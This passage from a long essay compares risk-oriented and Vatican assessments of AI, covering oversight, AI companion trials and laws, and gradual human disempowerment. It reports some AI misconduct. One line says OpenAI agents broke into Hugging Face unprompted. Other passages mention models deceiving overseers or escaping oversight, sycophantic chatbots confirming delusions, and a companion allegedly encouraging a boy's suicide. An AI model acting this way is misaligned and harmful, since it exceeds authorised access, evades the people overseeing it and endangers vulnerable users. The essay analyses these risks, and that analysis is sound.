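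The need for independent oversight follows from the claim that technology reflects the outlook of those who develop, own and use it. A company that checks its own product is likely to look for the harms it already considers important. It may test a tutoring program thoroughly for wrong answers without checking whether pupils stop trying to find answers themselves. Bengio and colleagues, who approach AI through its risks, also noted the lack of outside checks.

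The demand for a slower pace is the one most closely connected to the Vatican's anthropology. National Catholic Register's *International Theological Commission* summarises the Commission's view that responsibility must grow along with technological power. People acquire judgement slowly, through experience and through others, and nobody knows how to make a generation of teachers or judges mature twice as fast. If power grows faster than people's ability to take responsibility for it, the remaining option is to slow the growth of power.

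A risk assessor can also support a slower pace, because it gives testers time to find dangers before a release. But under that argument, a developer can resume once its safeguards meet a set standard. Under the anthropological argument, it should wait until people and institutions can use the system responsibly, which is much harder to establish and could justify an indefinite delay. Delay also harms people who would benefit from AI. The dicasteries themselves expect it to help doctors diagnose disease and to bring care to isolated patients, so a slower pace would make more sense for some uses than for others.

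### Why regulation and "more moral AI" are insufficient

Leo also maintains that regulation alone is insufficient. *Antiqua et Nova* gives a reason by citing the French Catholic writer Georges Bernanos, who was less worried about the number of machines than about people who learn from childhood to desire only what machines can give. Laws can restrict what companies sell, but they have much less influence on what people want. For example, the AI Act's transparency duties can require a label on a synthetic video without making viewers care whether it is true.

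The dicasteries therefore assign responsibilities to families, schools, companies and governments according to subsidiarity, the principle in Catholic social teaching that each level of society should do what belongs to it. A school can teach pupils to question an AI system's answer, and a parent can decide when a child gets a phone. Dividing responsibility this way makes the assessment more complete than one addressed only to regulators, but it also makes it easier for each group to leave the work to others.

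The encyclical also claims that a "more moral AI" is not enough. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and follow ethical principles, but on the view set out in 2025, this can't make a model a moral agent, because only people act freely, follow a conscience and accept the consequences. Someone still has to choose the principles, and whoever controls the model has great influence over the people who take its advice.

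Suppose, however, that developers chose the principles well and the model always gave excellent moral advice. A manager who always followed its advice on whether to dismiss each worker might treat his staff better than before, but he would have stopped deciding for himself. The dicasteries would see this as a loss for him, even if no worker was worse off. They quote the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy of human beings to transfer responsibility to a machine.

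Better training is still necessary, even if it is "not enough." An AI system that tends to deceive its overseers is more dangerous than one that doesn't, and improving its users' consciences would not remove that danger. For the risk of loss of control, better training lowers the probability that a capable model will try to escape oversight, but it doesn't address the risk that people will give up control because the model behaves well and seems to deserve their trust.

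### Two assessments published in the same week

*Antiqua et Nova* and the first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in the same week of January 2025. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and new technologies at Arizona State University, reads the safety report as a list of external threats and the Vatican note as an account of internal crises in how people understand themselves and live with one another.

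The space the note gives each topic supports him. The dicasteries spend 17 paragraphs on human intelligence before turning to the limits of AI, and one on the danger that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The safety scientists did not need a theory of the soul, and experts from thirty countries would have been unlikely to agree on one.

The two approaches differ even on the same subject. On employment, a risk assessor wants to know how many people will lose work and how quickly they will find more. The dicasteries would still have questions if everyone kept their job, because the work might have been reduced to following instructions from software.

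Maynard's contrast fits the rest of the note less well. There the dicasteries deal with discrimination, surveillance, fraud and the energy and water that AI consumes. They also warn that AI models may become harder to control as they get better at learning independently, a concern the safety scientists share. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, observed that the media had focused on the note's call for oversight and regulation, although much of the note is about human nature. News reports therefore made it look more like a list of external threats than it is.

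The external approach has an advantage in ranking dangers. The dicasteries considered misuse by malicious people more immediate than the theoretical risks of AI, and cited past atrocities as a warning. That was a reasonable judgement in January 2025. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any malicious user. After such an incident, a risk assessor can revise the ranking and state which estimate changed. The dicasteries expect people to respond as the effects of AI become clearer, but they offer no method for weighing new evidence.

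The Vatican documents' approach is more useful for identifying harms that occur without an attack or accident. Even if safeguards prevented every attack and accident on the safety scientists' list, people might still talk to each other less, lose interest in the truth and think of themselves as slow computers. Someone who checked only for external threats would miss these changes and judge the safeguards a success.

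### The objection from growing machine abilities

Claims about what machines can't do have a poor record, so a sceptic may doubt any assessment that depends on them. Some such claims in *Antiqua et Nova* already look dated. *Antiqua et Nova* describes narrow AI as typically designed for limited tasks such as translation or image classification, but a general-purpose model has since completed AISI's hardest cyber range.

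The dicasteries write that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment or establish authentic relationships, which leaves room for change. They are less cautious in a footnote on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a person can. There they state that such a system would remain merely functional even if it appeared truly intelligent. No test could refute this claim, because any impressive performance would count as another function.

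A sceptic can therefore object to either claim. The first may turn out to be false, and the second avoids that risk only because it rests on a philosophical and religious view of the mind. The argument from embodiment has the same problem. Engineers could put an AI system in a robot with cameras and touch sensors and let it learn over many years. The dicasteries would presumably answer that a robot's body is not a living one united with a soul. That may be true, but someone who doesn't believe in souls has no reason to accept it.

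The best reply is that most of the verdicts don't depend on these claims. The dicasteries hold that human dignity doesn't depend on what a person can do, so a machine's abilities can't diminish it. A worker under constant surveillance has the same complaint however capable the software is. The dicasteries also describe human rights as common ground with people who don't share their faith, so a secular reader can start from those rights and accept the conclusions on surveillance, deepfakes and social scoring.

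Other verdicts would need a new defence if a future system could make moral judgements and answer for its decisions. The dicasteries oppose autonomous weapons partly because machines lack moral judgement, and keep medical decisions with people because only people can take responsibility. An assessor would then have to argue that people are owed a human decision-maker anyway. Tasioulas's argument against robot judges would support that claim for court rulings but not for medical diagnoses.

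The dicasteries connect dignity with creation in God's image, so an AI system's behaviour could never show that it had dignity. This protects people from an unfavourable comparison with machines. But if AI systems could one day suffer, an assessor who relied only on this account of dignity might overlook their suffering.

The philosopher Joan Llorca Albareda rejects the underlying idea that AI causes an anthropological crisis, a breakdown in people's understanding of what they are. People fear such a crisis because machines seem to be acquiring properties once thought exclusively human. He argues that the problem is the concept of moral status, the standing that makes a being matter for its own sake, and attempts to assign it by checking for such properties. Human life has always involved technology, so a new machine does not by itself overturn what it means to be human.

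Although the Vatican texts describe an epochal change, the dicasteries trace the trouble to older habits of mind, especially the technocratic paradigm, and fear that AI will reinforce them. A firm can value its staff only for their output, for example, without using any AI. If human dignity never depended on being the most intelligent thing on earth, the arrival of something more intelligent doesn't threaten it.

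Llorca Albareda's argument is nevertheless a useful correction. An assessor who expects AI to cause a crisis may blame it for loneliness or distrust that has other causes, and may overlook a teacher or nurse who does good work with a new tool. But the argument doesn't show that all changes in human life are harmless, because people can become lonelier or less responsible without any confusion about what a human being is.

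### The objection that the texts offer no remedies

A second objection is that the Vatican names wrongs without explaining how to correct them, and *Antiqua et Nova* gives plenty of grounds for it. The dicasteries worry about the power of a few large companies but don't propose to break them up, tax them or open their models to others. They ask the international community to give high priority to workers' dignity and just wages, but this request, which governments are unlikely to oppose, doesn't require them to do anything.

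The documents make some demands that are specific enough to act on: that lethal autonomous weapons be banned, that nobody pass off AI as a person, that regulators supervise surveillance, and that a named human being bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI. The encyclical's calls for law, independent oversight and a slower pace answer more of the objection, but a legislator would still have to decide who appoints the overseers and which projects must slow down.

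Defenders can add that the Vatican's texts address Catholics in more than a hundred countries with very different laws, and a detailed proposal for one country would be useless in another. *Rerum novarum* gave Catholic politicians and trade unions reasons to demand a labour code without containing one itself. On this view, the Vatican's task is to explain what a good law should protect, and lawyers and engineers can work out how.

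That defence is fair as long as the principles can guide a choice between real options. They can for social scoring, where they rule out even an accurate system if it gives people no second chance. They help less when two goods conflict. A bishop who runs a Catholic hospital with too few nurses may have to choose between a program that assesses every patient promptly and human conversations for which half the patients wait six hours. *Antiqua et Nova* treats both respect for the sick and closeness to them as important, but the bishop would also need to know how many patients get worse while they wait.

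## AI companions assessed by both frameworks

Many people already use chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, although the dicasteries doubted that AI could form authentic relationships. Researchers call these chatbots AI companions. Some run on services built for the purpose, such as Character.AI, and others are general assistants such as ChatGPT. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once.

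### The harms on a risk assessor's list

Self-harm comes first because of its severity. In 2024 a 14-year-old boy took his own life after developing a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, which his family said had encouraged him. Tulfo and Liu report that the company settled with the family and in 2025 removed open-ended chat for users under 18. The settlement doesn't establish what caused the boy's death. Parents and former users have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT failed to prevent suicidal thoughts.

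The assessor would next list delusion, because a sycophantic chatbot flatters its users and agrees with them, and so may confirm a false belief that a friend would question. According to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*, 42 attorneys general warned that "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs may break consumer protection law. The assessor would also list manipulation by systems that use emotional appeals to keep a conversation going, and dependence. All of these risks are worse for children, who have less experience of relationships to compare with the chatbot.

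Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) give a more systematic list in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, sorting 21 concerns about treating AI as human-like into five groups: epistemic, affective, human agency, normative, and societal and institutional. Risk assessors therefore have enough concerns to list, but lack probabilities for them.

Lawsuits reveal individual cases, but they don't show how many people used the same product without harm, or how many a chatbot may have helped through a crisis. Ordinary trials are too small to detect changes in rare harms. If, for illustration, one person in 1,000 seriously harmed themselves in a year without an AI companion and 1.5 in 1,000 did so with one, researchers would need about 78,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest trials so far have had a few thousand participants, so they measure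 loneliness, mood and attachment instead.

### What the trials show

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each pairing one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

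On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign how long people talked. Someone whose marriage breaks down in the second week, for example, may both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier, and adjusting for loneliness at the start can't rule that out.

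The random assignment does support some conclusions about design. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users once the researchers adjusted for time spent. But the voice modes led people to talk for longer, so the adjustment removes part of the voice's effect. The advantages were also smaller among people who talked the most.

Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and AISI, tested the effect of a companion's warmth more directly. They made five versions of one language model, ranging from more distant to friendlier, by adding a steering vector (a pattern of numbers) to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. They randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults to one version for four weeks of weekday conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation each.

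At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and more interest in seeking AI companionship in the future. The researchers classed 23% of all participants as showing signs of dependence, meaning they increasingly wanted the AI while liking it less. One more person fell into this group for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one.

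Because the trial assigned versions at random, it gives good evidence that warmth causes attachment. The one-in-23 figure is less certain because it depends on a one-sided test that only just reached the usual standard for significance. The pattern is also not a clinical diagnosis. Warmth had no discernible effect on emotional or social health after a month, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large average effect. People who discussed emotional subjects ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. These results don't show whether a month with a chatbot is better than a month without one, because the single-conversation group came from a different trial.

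A smaller experiment with students comes closer to answering that question. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did, but was no better at reducing loneliness.

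This is good evidence that the human contact caused the improvement, at least for new students over two weeks, but not that companions make people lonelier. The researchers point out that students have many chances to meet people, so a companion might do more for an isolated older person. A 21-day trial with 183 people, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), likewise found that daily chats had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with word games. The word games were more habit-forming than the chats.

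The best evidence for longer periods is a survey of people who had chosen a companion for themselves. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This indirect effect was tiny. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity of use would be only about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being.

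Zhang and colleagues say the result is consistent with chatbots displacing human company. However, they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell. People who were already seeing fewer friends may have kept talking to their chatbots for that reason. Almost 63% of the original participants also dropped out, which a statistical correction can only partly offset.

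A fair risk assessment would conclude that AI companions have small average effects on adults over a few weeks, that warmer designs increase attachment without a matching benefit, and that nobody knows how often the severe harms occur. These conclusions would support letting adults use companions with safeguards and setting much stricter limits for children, especially since none of these studies tested children.

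### The rules on companions

Legislators have mostly taken that approach. California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user over several conversations, and excludes customer service tools. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a user could mistake it for a person, and must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. From 2027 they must also report each year on these protocols and on how often they refer users to crisis services, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026).

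In September 2026 the state replaced the law's rules for minors with stricter ones, known as Adam's Law. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists the main duties. Operators that admit children must assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed companion. By default, a child can use the companion for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, it sends no push notifications, and it doesn't remember earlier conversations, with some exceptions from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings.

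New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes further. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot may not lead a minor to believe that it "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions", or that it has a personal relationship with them. Tech:NYC, an industry group, called the wording vague and warned against cutting children off from tools that help them learn. Operators can face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026).

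China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that major platforms responded by removing their companion functions, which cut off millions of users from their existing conversations. A risk assessor should count this loss as a harm. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at parting rose most in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model.

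These laws address several measurable harms, but the evidence supports some provisions better than others. The crisis protocols address the most severe harm, and California's annual reports may eventually help researchers estimate how often it occurs. Disclosure prevents people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, but trial participants knew they were talking to AI and some became attached anyway. The time limits have little experimental support. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the average participant talked for about five minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, so the results don't show whether two hours is a sensible maximum.

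The memory rule may also do less than legislators hope. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model with access to their earlier conversations and found that this made little difference to most outcomes, while warmth mattered much more. New York comes closest to regulating warmth, by banning features that simulate companionship for minors. Legislators in both states had to act without trials on children.

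New York's ban also resembles an anthropological rule. A chatbot that tells a 15-year-old "I'm your friend" violates the ban even if she has slept better and done more homework since she started using it. Supporters defended the law mainly by pointing to dangerous features, but the rule prohibits the claim of friendship itself.

### What friendship requires

An anthropological assessor would begin with the activity the companion enters, in this case friendship. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that friends wish each other well for the other's sake, and that each knows the other does. He thought nobody could be friends with wine, because wine can't return the feeling and the drinker only hopes it will keep.

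A chatbot is a harder case than wine because it responds to the user. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind coherent, responsive language, much as people see faces in clouds. They argue that this may happen even when people know they are talking to a computer. On their account, people really do feel understood, but the feeling is weak evidence that anyone understands them.

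The experiment with students suggests that receiving sympathy is only part of what people need. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, thinks that people feel they matter when they can support someone else, and that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. To do that, researchers would have to vary how much support the students could give.

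Friends are also vulnerable to each other. If I tell a friend about an illness, she may worry about me, and if I forget her birthday, I can hurt her and have to apologise. A user can insult an AI companion, ignore it for a month and return to the same warm welcome, because it risks nothing by being patient. A teenager who practises friendship this way won't learn how to repair a friendship.

Not every good relationship requires mutual vulnerability. A therapist shouldn't depend on a patient, and a daughter may love a father with severe dementia who no longer knows who she is. But the father can still be frightened or comforted, and the therapist doesn't claim to be a friend. Neither defence applies to an AI companion that simulates friendship, unless AI systems can fare well or badly, which no behavioural test has settled.

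In these relationships, the user is vulnerable to a company. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, it affected an estimated 800,000 users, according to Bye and Kuhlmann, and many protested. A human friend may also leave, but usually not because a business stops offering a product. An anthropological assessor could therefore object to the power that a companion gives its maker, even if the maker has never misused it.

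NHPR's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* paraphrases Leo XIV's worry in *Magnifica Humanitas* that people may not only mistake a chatbot for a person but also lose the desire to seek other people at all. Disclosure rules address only the first danger. The second would also be hard to detect from what users report, because people who no longer want company wouldn't complain about lacking it.

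Researchers have not yet measured this desire for human company well. Zhang and colleagues recorded time spent with people, but a bedridden woman may see nobody and still long for visitors. Kirk and colleagues found that warm AI increased the wish for more AI companionship, but people can want both kinds of company. The student experiment is somewhat reassuring. After it ended, students who had texted a person were more likely to keep up the habit than those who had chatted with Sam, so two weeks of sympathy from the chatbot had not made it the more attractive option.

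### A companion that makes its users happier

The two frameworks differ most clearly over AI companions that benefit their users. Some studies have found that companions reduce loneliness and help users feel heard, so such benefits are plausible. In one hypothetical case, a widower of 82 who can't leave his flat talks to a companion every evening. He knows that it is a program, it never urges him to keep talking, and after a year he rates his life at 7 out of 10 instead of 5. In this hypothetical, large trials also show similar gains for people like him, without any increase in self-harm or dependence.

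A risk assessor would approve the product and might even want health insurers to pay for it. An anthropological assessor would still ask, among other things, whether anybody needs the widower. His companion may ask him for advice about tomatoes, but it doesn't grow any. The assessor would also ask what the satisfaction rating measures, since it would rise by the same two points whether his life contained more of what he values or he had stopped hoping for visitors.

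In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar argument with his "experience machine", which could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they were. On this view, if a widower wants somebody to care about him, a program that makes him feel cared for hasn't given him what he wanted.

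That argument is weaker in the widower's case than it first appears. He isn't in a tank, he knows he is talking to a program, and he may want only conversation. Refusing him the companion wouldn't give him a human friend. The anthropological objection here is like objecting to painkillers because they don't heal the injury, which is true but a poor reason to withhold them.

The better objection concerns other people. The widower's daughter may visit less often because he seems content, and the council may cut its visiting service because the companion is cheaper. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about reciprocity, that when someone turns to a chatbot, friends and relatives also lose that person's company and support. A trial that measures only users would miss this loss. The assessment should also include the loneliness of a neighbour who used to enjoy playing cards with him.

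The objection to a beneficial companion is stronger for a 15-year-old, who has decades of relationships ahead of her and is still learning how to disagree with friends and make up afterwards. A companion that spared her those difficulties could make her happier now but less capable of friendship at 25. A risk assessor could include that as a delayed harm, but measuring it would mean following her for ten years, and by then the product would have changed many times.

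### The objection that experts override users

Many users would say that both assessors are asking the wrong people. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that regulators, companies and clinicians treat users' accounts of their relationships with AI as symptoms. If a woman says her companion matters to her, they take this as evidence of the dependence they were looking for, and if she disagrees, they take that as further evidence. When users protested the loss of GPT-4o, critics cited their distress as proof that such attachments are dangerous, without first considering whether the users had lost something valuable.

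Bye and Kuhlmann acknowledge the harms and accept that companies can exploit people by simulating care. They do not claim that chatbots really are friends. They argue that anyone who wants to overrule people's accounts of their own experience should begin by presuming those people competent, give sufficient grounds for setting their accounts aside, and remain open to correction. They are particularly concerned about neurodivergent users, such as autistic people, who often know what AI is but relate to it differently. They add that for some isolated people, the alternative to an AI companion is no company at all rather than a human friend.

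Critics also distinguish warning people about a product ("This chatbot may try to keep you talking") from telling them how to interpret their own experience ("What you feel is not companionship"). The anthropological framework is much more likely to do the second, so the criticism applies to it more than to the risk-oriented framework, whose verdicts usually concern what the product does.

Risk assessors face this problem too, because their evidence consists largely of users' own answers to questions about loneliness and well-being. If they trust a man when he says he is lonely, they need a reason to distrust him when he says his companion helps. A randomised trial can supply that reason, because although he is the best judge of how he feels now, he can't know how he would have felt after a year without the companion.

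The criticism holds for users' experience, but not for every question about companions. A user can say with authority whether a conversation comforted her, but she has no special knowledge of whether the program cares about her or why its maker designed it to sound sad when she leaves. Using the product can also influence her view of it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with a warm version made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. This gives assessors a reason to consider how users came to hold that belief, though it doesn't show that the belief is false.

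Experts can also overstate what they know. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that people don't get a sense of being known from a chatbot "because, in the end, there's nothing there". The evidence on whether people feel known is mixed. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt better understood by warm versions than by cold ones, although the feeling declined over the month. Epley's explanation that "there's nothing there" is a claim about minds, which a study of conversations can't establish.

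### Where the assessments agree, and what could change them

Both assessors would object to a companion that encourages suicide, pretends to be human or pleads with users not to log off, and both would be stricter about children's use. Both could also prefer the design Zhang and colleagues suggest, in which a companion joins a group of friends or family and helps them talk to each other instead of competing for the user's attention. A risk assessor would welcome the extra human contact, and an anthropological assessor would be glad that the users still had each other to care for.

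The two frameworks conflict over adults who are doing well. On present evidence, a risk assessor has little reason to object to a contented user who has no human friends and doesn't want any. An anthropological assessor may think the user has lost something important, but should be slow to turn that judgement into a ban, because the user may understand his own life better than the assessor does. It would be more reasonable to limit what companies may simulate and to make sure the user still has real opportunities to meet people.

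Longer trials could change the risk assessment. They would need to include people who already want an AI companion, assign some of them to go without one for a while, and measure their contact with other people from the start. If companions reduced loneliness over a year without reducing that contact, the case for time limits would weaken, at least for adults. Assessing rare harms would still require incident records that show how many people used each product.

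The anthropological assessment needs evidence that few trials collect. Researchers could ask whether long-term users still want human company, whether they help their friends when it is inconvenient, and whether relatives visit them less. Leo XIV's worry would be much weaker if shy people used companions to practise and then went out more, and somewhat stronger if users reported high satisfaction while their friends stopped calling. Such findings could help a parent or a care home make a better decision, though they would not settle whether a chatbot is a friend, which also depends on what a friend is.

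## Human disempowerment by advanced AI

Some public warnings about advanced AI concern humanity as a whole. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a statement that, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe it, urged world leaders to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September.

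The 2023 statement is purely risk-oriented. It ranks one extremely severe outcome with other large dangers and does not address how people would live if they survived.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 is about AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its preamble lists extinction as one concern alongside economic obsolescence, disempowerment and "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control". According to the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the statement, the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that development would be safe and under control and the public strongly supports it.

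Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, but the list is much more varied. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. These people are unlikely to share a view of what a human being is. Their agreement shows that people can object to losing control for very different reasons, though it doesn't show how probable the danger is.

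Signing the 2025 statement is also a stronger commitment. The head of an AI company could sign the 2023 statement and keep building AI, because he could see his own safety work as reducing the risk, but he couldn't consistently sign the 2025 statement while trying to build superintelligence.

Its two conditions roughly match the two frameworks. Whether a system is safe and controllable is a question for a risk assessor. Public consent is separate, since people could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. But consenting once only weakly protects self-government, because a public might agree to superintelligence and never have a say again.

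The frameworks agree most closely on disempowerment, the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives or their societies. A risk assessor would rate it very severe, because it could affect everyone and might be impossible to undo. It would also leave people unable to correct other harms. An anthropological assessor would object to it even if no other harm followed, because people who can't influence what happens to them have lost much of what the German Ethics Council calls human authorship.

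### How institutions could stop needing people

Developers use capability tests to look for AI systems that might actively escape control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without such an escape or a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, though not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems depend on them. Shops sell coffee to people who have money, and most people get money by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour about 60%.

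States likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to pay for schools, and one that orders its army to fire on a crowd must consider that the soldiers may refuse. Even harmful ideologies have needed people to spread them, so one that destroyed its followers would tend to disappear with them.

AI may remove this need. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose business to a faster competitor, and a state that does so may fall behind its rivals. Expecting automation can also change what people do before the technology is ready. If people believe that AI will soon do all translation, students have little reason to train as translators and employers have little reason to train them. There will then be fewer good human translators, which makes automation more attractive.

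As institutions need people less, people also lose deliberate influence over them. Strikers have little bargaining power if their employer can replace them with software. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. AI could also make existing bad incentives worse, for example by finding more effective ways to keep people watching content that harms them.

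The last part of the argument is that these systems influence one another. The state may restrain companies, and public opinion may restrain the state, but companies can also influence both, as tobacco companies did when they spent decades shaping laws and attitudes. A company that profits from replacing its staff can use some of the money to lobby against rules that would stop it.

Attempts to help people economically can also weaken their political influence. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays a generous income to everyone who has lost a job. These people can still buy what they want, but they now depend on the government for their income, and the government has less reason to listen to them because it no longer needs their taxes.

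Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. In the relative form, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks.

Rising wealth can hide human disempowerment. Suppose people direct 95% of spending and AI systems 5%. If human spending grows by 2% a year and AI spending by 20%, after 30 years people spend 81% more than before, but their share of the total has fallen to about 13%. Nobody has become poorer, and the usual economic statistics show strong growth.

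Kulveit and colleagues would still call this an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most resources towards its own ends. Their argument goes beyond ordinary risk assessment, which identifies harm by whether someone's life has got worse. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose communities have little influence in the states around them.

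"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests remedies including tracking AI's share of GDP, limiting what AI systems may own and developing faster democratic procedures. It acknowledges that limits would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and that companies and countries would be tempted to evade them. It also says that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

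An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. People usually imagine it as a single disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this "decisive" kind with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms, which researchers usually class as ethical or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

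In Jedlička's main scenario, summarised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), manipulation, security threats, surveillance, distrust, economic disruption and rights violations gradually converge and weaken a society until it collapses irreversibly.

An assessor who scores each harm separately will miss how one harm can make another more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe shock such as a cyberattack on banks and power stations has a 10% chance of happening each year, and that a society whose people trust one another fails to recover from 1% of such shocks, while a distrustful one fails to recover from 20%. The annual chance of collapse is then 0.1% in the first society and 2% in the second. Over 20 years, the chance is about 2% in the first and 33% in the second. Distrust makes collapse many times more likely in this example, even though an assessor might have rated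 it a minor harm on its own.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis gives risk assessors a reason to consider matters they often leave to philosophers, such as whether citizens can still trust and understand one another. It is still a risk argument, because it is concerned with what the loss of trust may lead to. Nobody knows where the critical threshold lies, or whether there is one. The figures above are invented because no real ones exist.

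### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička objects that both scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and people as almost passive. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team both describe feedback that makes the danger grow, but not feedback that would limit it. Jedlička prefers a metaphor from Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

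People also act on their expectations. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to make them powerless may strike or vote for a ban long before it could. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity". The 2025 statement and the new laws on AI companions are small signs of such resistance.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. People may notice what is happening and still fail to stop it, because a country that gives up AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence may lose ground to countries that don't. Resistance also works best while institutions still need people. They agree that intervention is still possible. Jedlička's objection therefore makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but doesn't remove the pressures behind it. It also offers little reassurance,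 since he expects that fear of AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

People may not owe their influence to their usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democratic governments take great care not to upset them. Enslaved people did an enormous amount of work that their owners depended on, but this did not give them rights. Law, habit and moral conviction also affect how much influence people have.

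Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners' votes count because other people, including officials, judges and police officers, carry out the result. If AI systems did those jobs, the votes might count for less. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to weaken legal protection, for example by drafting statutes so complex that citizens can't understand them without AI. That may happen, but it is a separate prediction that needs its own evidence. The need for human labour is best seen as one of several supports for human influence.

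Owning the AI may not let people keep their power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's historical argument that English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs who understood the new economy better. One case doesn't establish a rule, but it shows that owning valuable property may not be enough when the source of wealth changes.

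### The charge of distraction

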